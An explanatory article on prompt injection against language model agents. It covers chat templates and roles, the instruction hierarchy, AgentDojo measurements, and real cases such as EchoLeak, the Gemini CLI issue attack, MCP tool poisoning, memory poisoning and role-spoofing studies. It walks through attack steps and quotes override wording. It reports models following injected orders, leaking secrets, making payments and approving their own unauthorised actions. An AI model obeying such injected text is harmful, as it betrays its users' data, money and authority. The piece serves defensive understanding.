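# Prompt injection, impersonated sources and mislabelled content in language model inputs, and the defences against them

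## How text enters a language model's context, and why instructions and data mix

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will later process, such as a web page, an email or a job application. If the model acts on them, the attacker has steered someone else's software without breaking into it. The instructions may be undisguised, made to look like a message from the user or the developer, or placed in mislabelled content, such as a document wrongly marked as having passed a check.

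Prompt injection became publicly known in 2022, when companies were starting to build products on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and it usually resulted in an embarrassing reply. Models now also act as agents that read mail, browse the web and run code for their users, so an injected instruction can lead to an action. Developers respond by screening incoming text, training models to prioritize some sources over others, and restricting what a model can do after it reads untrusted text. The limits of each defence depend on what the model receives as input.

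### Tokens, templates and roles

A language model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a word or a piece of a word. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes how probable each possible next token is, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The context window is all the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output. The model receives nothing else about the task, so it gets the name of a paragraph's source file or author only if the surrounding software also puts that name in the window as tokens.

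A chat with alternating speakers is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of open models. The developer's program holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role, the label for the message's source. A chat template turns this list into one string and puts markers between the messages. Many of the markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning and no linguistic one. Software that handles special tokens correctly never produces one from ordinary text, so a stranger cannot create a message boundary just by typing a marker's name.

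Models learn what the markers mean during training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models built from the same base model, but they use different markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that moved identical text from one role to another, had to record the opening and closing markers separately for every model. According to Hugging Face's guide, the template normally ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant message, so that the model writes a reply. If the developer leaves that marker out, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

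A message's role also does not prove who wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer, user, assistant for the model, and tool for the output of programs. The application assigns the role. Developers can submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote, and the user role covers both input from end users and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A user message may therefore contain a request, a pasted article, or a mix of the two.

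### How a stranger's text joins the stream

An agent can call tools, which are programs that fetch a page, search a mailbox or make a payment. A system or developer message lists the tools and the syntax for each. To call a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it, and the application runs the program and appends the result to the conversation as a new message with the tool role. The model then runs again on the whole sequence, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message that ends its turn. OpenAI points out that some of these calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

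Any tool call can bring untrusted content into the context window, meaning text written by someone with no authority to instruct the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The user asks for the latest email, which contains a line about a meeting followed by an order to forward the entire inbox to an outside address. The assistant receives the order in the same tool result as the meeting time the user wanted, and it starts forwarding the emails.

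In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a plainer case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The piece describes a system for recruiters that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then supplies each candidate's CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview.

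At first, the recruiter's software holds the developer's instruction and the stranger's CV separately. The software then extracts the text of the CV. Extraction commonly keeps the hidden sentence but loses whatever hid it, such as white type on a white page, so the model receives text that a human reader would miss. In a simple design, the software then joins the pieces into one stream: a marker that opens a message, the scoring instruction, the candidate's jobs and degrees with the hidden sentence among them, a marker that closes the message, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model computes the first token of its verdict from that sequence.

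When the program joins the developer's instruction and the CV into one stream of tokens, it loses the structure that showed which words were the developer's. The stream then contains two instructions about the same CV, one from the developer and one from the candidate, and nothing in the tokens of either shows who wrote it. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task in the system message and the third party's text in a separate user message, so that a marker separates them. But the marker is also just input, and whether it outweighs the candidate's sentence depends on what the model learned in training.

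### Injection and jailbreaking

The CV is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that the model later reads, without interacting with the model. In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the instructions, as when a user of a translation service tries to make it do something else. In both cases, text makes a model act on instructions from someone who has no authority to give them.

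People often call jailbreaking "prompt injection" too. Wallace and colleagues use "jailbreaking" for attempts to escape the safety behaviour a model learned in training, which often contradict no earlier instruction. For example, a user who wants a phishing email may look for a way round the rule against writing one. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", objected to conflating the two in a 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. His definition of prompt injection requires that somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

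The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, which is reasonable because both manipulate a model through crafted input. Separating the two is more useful for choosing a defence. A jailbreaking user acts against the developer's rules, while an indirect injection is a stranger's attack on the user, who would gladly help to stop it. A jailbreak also typically seeks something the model should refuse to anybody, whereas an injected request can be ordinary, such as forwarding an email to an outside address, which the mailbox's owner may have good reason to do. The injected request is an attack only because of where it came from, so a filter that looks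 for harmful subject matter may not catch it.

### The origins of the term and the comparison with SQL

Several people noticed the weakness in 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) recounts how the company privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) attributes the report to Jon Cefalu. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack", and Willison has since credited that post as the origin of the term. The public learned of the problem in September from Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that itself told the model to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain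 directions meant to trick it. A day after the first examples appeared, Willison independently proposed the same name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

In these cases the attacker was typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, showing that an attacker with no access to an application could plant instructions where the application was likely to retrieve them. Instructions on a web page could affect Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through the browser's sidebar even when the user could not see them on the page. Greshake and colleagues likened processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

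Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older flaw in programs that query databases using the language SQL. A vulnerable program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, between two quotation marks in a prewritten command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the data ends early and the database runs whatever follows as part of the command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the username separately as a value. The database cannot interpret that value as an instruction, whatever characters it contains.

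Willison at first hoped for something similar, a way to call a model with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another. One GPT-3 model already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections in the input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted having "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By April 2023 Willison thought parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models. David C explains that a programmer can enforce the separation in a database because the engine handles commands and values differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the two fields in the developer's interface as one sequence of tokens.

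Databases and language models are also used differently. A database has no need to let a customer's surname determine which command it runs, but an agent's user may want a document to determine what the agent does next. OpenAI gives the example of an employee who tells an assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, after an attacker has altered the page. A model that disregarded every instruction in retrieved text would be safe here, but it couldn't do the job when the page was genuine. Wallace and colleagues describe the same trade-off for lower-ranked messages in general, where never following instructions would prevent injection but make the model much less useful.

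David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The argument supports this conclusion if it means that models, as currently designed, cannot themselves guarantee resistance to injection. It does not establish how often a well-trained model will fail, which can only be determined by measurement.

David C would rather compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to use its powers on that party's behalf. The candidate in the CV example cannot approve applications, but the scoring system can, and the hidden sentence causes it to use that power for the candidate. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the designer's task becomes lowering the chance of an attack and limiting its effects. If the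 system has tools, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker those tools directly. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C is also wary of products that block lists of known phrases.

### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, use a different comparison, with an operating system. In their account, a model treats every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, which gives code full control of a computer. Operating systems prevent this with levels of privilege, and the instruction hierarchy applies the same idea to models. Developers' instructions outrank users', and tool output ranks lowest. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones. If a developer has set up a car sales bot and the user asks for Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. If the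 user orders it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. For web pages and tool results, Wallace and colleagues used a blunter rule, that the model should ignore any instruction found there.

OpenAI's version in the *Model Spec* has more levels. Fixed root rules come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines that context can override. Assistant and tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside any other message, unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to it. By this standard, the CV's hidden sentence has no authority, whichever message contains it. But the ranking describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Providers train models to follow the ranking, and *When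 Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that correct labelling is therefore a security requirement, because text that acquires a privileged label, even by forgery, gains influence over the model.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate alone can make a bad defence look good, because a system that blocks everything scores zero. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags or blocks, and the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes.

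A detector, a model that scores input as injected or clean, can have a low false positive rate per input and still interrupt many tasks. Suppose it checks every tool result and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 18 tool calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. If any alarm stops the agent, false alarms will stop roughly one such task in six.

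*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that appears throughout the research on defences, combines these measures. It has four simulated workplaces with working tools and dummy data. Each workplace has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments, and a set of injection tasks, the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The security cases are all the pairings of a user task with an injection task in the same workplace.

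| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The injected text appears in places where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will look while doing the user's task. Afterwards, fixed code checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the message. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report benign utility (the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present), utility under attack (the share of security cases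 in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects) and the targeted attack success rate.

That last figure needs careful interpretation, because an agent may try to carry out the attacker's task and fail. One travel task told the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The model often did only one of the two, so the benchmark recorded a success rate of 0%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They thought this was probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions.

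The choice of attacks matters at least as much. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without the defence in mind, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo to let others add new attacks. They also took a small step towards adaptive testing by counting an attack as successful if any of four differently worded injections worked, which raised the attack success rate by 10% over their best single wording.

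Researchers have kept using AgentDojo with newer models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its workplaces, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 task pairs. An AgentDojo score can come from a static or an adaptive test, depending on which attacks the researchers ran.

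## Where injected instructions come from in deployed systems

An indirect prompt injection must pass through four stages. Someone places text where an application may find it, the application retrieves the text into the context window, the model treats the text as an instruction, and the application turns the model's output into an action or a disclosure. An attacker fully controls only the first stage, which requires nothing more than permission to write somewhere. Anyone can register a domain, email a known address or report a bug on a public code project.

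At the second stage, the attacker needs an agent to read the material during someone else's task. Filling a page with search keywords can improve the odds, but the attacker usually can't choose the reader or the moment. The text must also survive conversion from a page or file into tokens. At the third stage, the attacker controls only the wording, because the developer has chosen the model, its other instructions and any detector that screens the input. At the fourth, the attacker is limited to the deployed system's tools and permissions, so an order to transfer money achieves nothing if the assistant can't make payments.

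An attempt can fail at any of these points. But placing text takes very little effort, and one web page can reach many users' agents.

### Web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, including some found through two services that scan internet-connected machines. In the main sample, from the public web archive Common Crawl, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections. People posting jobs or goods on someone else's platform wrote 17.6%, and the remaining 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

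About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata for search engines, and HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends ahead of a page. Authors can also hide text within the visible page by shrinking it, matching its colour to the background or moving it off the screen. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes scripts that assemble the text only after the page has loaded, so a scanner that inspects only the original source will miss it. Yet plain visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Some authors put the instruction in the footer, where few people look.

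Text hidden from people may not reach the model either. More than half of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which are discarded by software that extracts only a page's text. To measure how a page's format affects whether models follow injections, they asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, supplying each page in four forms. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. Their explanation for the higher rate on plain text is that it loses the markup showing that a passage was hidden, as happened with the hidden sentence in the CV. The low rate on raw responses is less reassuring than it looks, because 25.8% of those runs ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to inputs too long for some models. In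 six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

### Email, calendars and documents

Email is a more direct route than the web, because the attacker can choose the victim and the mail system delivers the text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that an attack through the data or tools an assistant uses may not need direct input from the user. Calendar invitations arrive in much the same way. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers used one malicious invitation to extract a user's saved passwords from Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Such browsers act inside the user's logged-in sessions, so they can carry out injected instructions with the user's access.

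An outsider can also send or share a document, which the recipient's assistant may retrieve much later when answering a question on the same subject. Criminals have begun trying to inject instructions by email. In May 2026, Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) noted that researchers had identified phishing campaigns that used indirect prompt injection.

### Code repositories and tool descriptions

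Anyone can report a problem to a public code project as an "issue" or propose a change as a "pull request", and many projects now have agents that sort and answer these automatically. In December 2025 the company Aikido Security disclosed that this had left Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, open to prompt injection. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts that Aikido's researcher Rein Daelman submitted an issue containing hidden instructions. The project's automation placed the text of the issue directly in the agent's prompt, and the agent ran commands that leaked the project's access keys. Daelman needed no special access, because the agent already had the keys. Google patched the flaw within four days.

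Coding agents also load settings and instruction files from a project when a developer opens it. Check Point Research found that a malicious settings file could make Anthropic's Claude Code run an attacker's command before the developer had seen the file. This was not strictly prompt injection, because the software executed the setting without the attacker having to deceive the model, but it used the same entry point, a file that someone else's agent would load. The flaw has since been patched, but self-spreading malware later planted itself in Claude Code and other coding tools in real attacks.

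Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked source of untrusted content. An agent decides which tool to call by reading a description of each, and whoever supplies a tool usually writes its description. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated an MCP server that offered a harmless-looking tool for random facts and later changed its description. The new description contained instructions about a different, legitimate tool for WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. According to SmarterArticles, the user never had to approve the malicious tool, because the agent sent the messages with the WhatsApp tool the user had already approved.

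### Stored memory

An ordinary injection lasts only as long as its text remains in the context window. But many assistants save facts and preferences and load them into later conversations. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to save the attacker's text, that text returns in sessions that have no connection to the original page or email.

Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, study a delayed form of this attack. A single untrusted tool result, such as an email, plants an instruction in the agent's long-term memory. The instruction stays inactive until the user discusses finance, health or identity, and then causes the agent to send that information to the attacker. The email therefore doesn't need to arrive while the user is doing something sensitive. ITPro reports that the security company Forcepoint found a variant that needs no later command, in which a poisoned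 page or document can plant a fake supplier or support contact that the assistant may present as fact months afterwards.

Businesses already use injected instructions to influence what AI assistants remember, as a form of marketing. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* says that in February 2026 Microsoft's Defender researchers reported more than 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 14 industries, found by reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* adds that these were legitimate businesses and that they used "Summarize with AI" buttons. The figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant's later recommendations changed.

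### The three-part danger condition

An attacker can steal information through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted content lets an outsider instruct the agent indirectly. An agent that cannot send information out can still be misled, but the attacker will not receive the data.

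The channel through which data can leave a system is often hard to recognise. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to fetch web addresses, and a web address can contain data. For example, when a program requests an image from an outside server, the server's owner can read the full address.

The condition covers data theft but not other harms, which can occur when an agent reads untrusted content and has the power to act. An agent with a payment tool can lose its user's money without reading anything confidential, and a coding agent can delete files without contacting anyone.

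### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2025, Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software, could read a user's files and messages, retrieve email from outside the organisation, and include links and images in its answers. Microsoft had added a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser policy that allowed images only from approved domains. The company Aim Security found an attack that bypassed all three defences and named it EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from the public disclosure.

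1. The attacker sends an employee an email worded as an ordinary business request to a human reader. The detector does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, and Copilot's search function retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It puts sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer, using a link format that the filter does not recognise, and does not mention the email.
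4. The employee's program tries to display the image automatically. The request goes to a Microsoft service on the approved list, which passes it on to the attacker's server with the data inside.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because it doesn't require the employee to click on anything in the email or the answer. It still depends on the employee asking Copilot a question, in normal use, that brings up the email.

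Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the link format and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts. Stripping the links blocks one way for data to leak. Keeping external email away from the model removes the untrusted content itself, but also any useful information in it.

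They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to extract data from a production system. The attack worked on a real product, but researchers carried it out, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Willison considered it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

### AWS Kiro, July 2026

Researchers at the security company Intezer attacked Kiro, a programming environment from Amazon Web Services with a built-in agent. According to Adversa AI, the injected text was on a web page, in letters one pixel high. When the agent read the page, the text caused it to rewrite the file that lists Kiro's MCP servers. Kiro then automatically started an attacker-controlled server with the developer's privileges on the machine. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-10591 on 22 July, and Kiro version 0.11.130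 fixed it.

In EchoLeak, the attacker had to get data out using features Copilot already had. With Kiro, the injected text added a new tool, so a security review that listed the agent's tools beforehand would have missed the one that did the damage. A developer applying the three-part condition therefore has to consider what an agent can add to itself as well as what it starts with.

At least one attack on an agent that month used no injected text. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security got Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar by having another browser extension forge the user's click on a built-in task. A defence that examines only the text a model reads would not have stopped this attack.

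### Attempts observed and harm shown

Researchers and security companies have published several counts of injections in real use. Most count text that somebody placed, which corresponds to the first of the four stages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found by apparent purpose, and some injections have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
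| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the response |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secrets |

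Many of the people who write these injections are website owners trying to keep automated readers away, and very few are trying to obtain data. In the Common Crawl sample, injections appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million addresses searched. This is a minimum, because the search looked for known English phrases and so missed disguised and foreign-language text. It would also miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Models complied in 81 of the 5,200 test runs (1.6%). They were summarising a page and had no tools, so this rate applies only to the third stage.

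Google also searched Common Crawl, with similar results. Many of its early matches were harmless research papers and security articles that quote injections to explain them. After removing these, Google found pranks, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and some malicious attacks, SecurityWeek reports. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google still saw few advanced attacks. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, it inferred that attackers had not yet used published research at scale. Neither count covers much social media.

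The most widely repeated figure comes from Check Point Research, which reported in July 2026 that detections of longer malicious inputs had risen roughly fivefold between March and May, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed in May. Detections of short malicious inputs stayed broadly stable, according to its full report. Check Point did not count indirect injections separately. It inferred that they had grown because long inputs are more typical of attacks carried in documents, web pages and tool output. By August, SmarterArticles was making the stronger claim that detections of indirect prompt injection had risen fivefold. Check Point's inference is plausible, but a detection may be a false alarm, and it does not show whether the model followed the malicious instructions.

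Unit 42 documented individual sites. Its main case, from December 2025, was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 separate injection attempts on one page, all apparently meant to make an automated reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed advertisement checker. Its twelve other cases include pages that try to make an agent donate money, send $5,000 to a PayPal account, delete a database or write a flattering review of a spa. Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, so an instruction to delete a database counts as "critical" even if no agent ever reads it. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents in its data. The nearest category in Khodayari and colleagues' count, destructive or disruptive commands, accounts for about 1%, but the two teams drew on very different samples.

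*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler at the start of July 2026, examines two campaigns. In the first, the attacker built a page resembling documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords to rank highly in searches. In hidden text and metadata, the attacker claimed that an agent needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. The page showed human visitors the same payment options. In the second campaign, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to rank the site as the official address. The report also includes a site selling running shoes from one of Unit 42's cases, so the two companies' findings partly overlap.

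Zscaler then tested both sites on its own agent, using 26 models. For the first site, it gave the agent a payment tool with no spending limit, in a sandbox without real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the false DeBank site when the agent also had the genuine one for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the false one when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

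These tests show that the payment page could work on some models if an agent had the means to pay, but not that it ever took money from a real user's agent. The wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small amount the page requested, and Zscaler suspected that the money came from earlier attacks. The wallet's history would not show card payments, so it can't rule out victims who paid by card. Zscaler's report did not find that the campaigns caused financial losses, but the OECD's incident monitor recorded them as "resulting in financial losses" in an AI-generated summary, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026).

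## Text that impersonates the user, the system or the model

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should follow the user's requests and ignore orders in tool output. An attacker can exploit this ranking by role spoofing, which is making injected text look like a message from a more trusted role. For example, the attacker might write an order on a web page so that it looks like a message from the user. Role spoofing works when the model treats text as coming from the role it resembles, whatever its label, an error that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls role confusion. A model that ranks its sources as its developer intended may therefore still obey the attacker, because it has misidentified the source.

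### How a model could identify the speaker

Ordinary text should never produce the special token that opens each message, so a model could identify the source of any passage by finding the nearest opening token before it and reading the role name that follows. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, needs only two layers to do this. The first layer flags each role name that immediately follows a genuine opening token. The second retrieves the most recent flagged role name. The proof covers any conversation up to a fixed length, even if an attacker has typed imitation markers into it.

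The rule fails if the software running the model lets untrusted text produce real special tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that vLLM, a common program for serving open models, converts a marker's name inside a tool result into the real token. They tested the same forged messages with real special tokens and with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers cut the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open models. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points, because the model inferred from the text alone that a new message seemed to begin. When they suppressed the model's reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points.

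A standard setting splits the markers in this way, but only if the model's configuration declares them as special tokens. In 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, the setting misses the markers around tool calls or results. Anyone who runs an open model therefore has to check how it encodes those markers. Even correct encoding doesn't prevent all role spoofing, which can succeed with ordinary text alone.

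### Writing style as evidence of the speaker

A model can also guess the speaker from content. A short request probably comes from the user, and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Ye and colleagues built "role probes" to measure how such guesses compare with the actual labels. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. Role and style go together in real conversations, so a probe trained on real conversations could learn either one. Ye and colleagues therefore trained their probes on neutral web text, with identical passages wrapped in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, assistant, and the private reasoning that many models write before answering. Only the markers differed, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect on the activations.

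The probe gives each token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought". They measured it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, CoTness averaged 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. When they removed every marker, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning averaged 85%, and the probe gave it only a 2% probability of being user text.

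The same thing happened with other roles and models. In 200 real conversations on four open models, the probes gave user-style text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user even when it was marked as tool output. An indirect prompt injection worded like a user's request has the same mismatch between style and markers.

To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style, concluding that it should comply with a harmful request. They added the forgery to a user message and tried it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Attack success averaged about 60%, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The forged-reasoning attacks were also jailbreaks, because the user wanted the harmful answer, but the forgery worked as an indirect injection too. When an agent had to summarise a web page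 containing a fake user command, most models leaked a file of secrets in no more than 2% of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

Two further experiments provide evidence against persuasion as the reason the forgeries worked. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Ye and colleagues also had a model rephrase the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing wording typical of the target's reasoning. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning.

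To test ordinary injections against agents, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for a single command to upload a secrets file, some of which stated that the command came from the user. They sampled 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the probe identified the command as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The probe needed only the input, so it could predict the likelihood of success before the model wrote anything. This is weaker evidence of cause than the rewriting experiment because the framings also differed in other ways, but the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role each framing declared.

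The experiments show that the tested models did not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026) read the study more broadly, as confirming that models cannot do so. The probes covered only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a later account for general readers, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) add that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. These models seem to have learned to distrust their own reasoning instead of correctly identifying its source. Ye and colleagues consider this distrust a safety problem in itself.

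Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. The same account describes a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that does this could supply its own approval for an action the user never authorised.

### Forged messages in tool results

Edelman and colleagues imitated both a user's style and the chat format. Their injected text looked like the continuation of a conversation, with markers typed as ordinary characters and a new request from the "user". They tested it on each model with more than 100 random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office.

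Many of AgentDojo's attack tasks are suspicious enough for a model to refuse them from anyone, so refusing one that arrives in an email doesn't show that the model identified the request's source. Edelman and colleagues therefore also had the real user make the same request, after the model had finished the user's original task. Dividing the success rate for injected requests by the rate for the user's requests shows how similarly the model treated the two.

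| Model | Injected requests completed | Real user requests completed | Injected rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the difference is within the margin of error. A ratio near 100% means that a forged request worked about as often as a real one. It does not mean that nearly every attack works, since Opus 5 completed fewer than a third of the injected tasks.

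The researchers assumed a permissive threat model, in which the attacker could put any characters into a tool result and the software did not escape them. Escaping rewrites characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't imitate formatting. AgentDojo normally does this by converting results to YAML, a text format. The attacker still could not insert real special tokens, so a model that used those tokens correctly would have been safe.

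Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with escaping on two models. GPT-5.4's ratio was 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON. On Opus 5, the attack failed with YAML, but the ratio reached 83.6% with JSON. The lack of escaping therefore doesn't account for most of the effect on GPT-5.4, and the result for Opus 5 depended heavily on the format.

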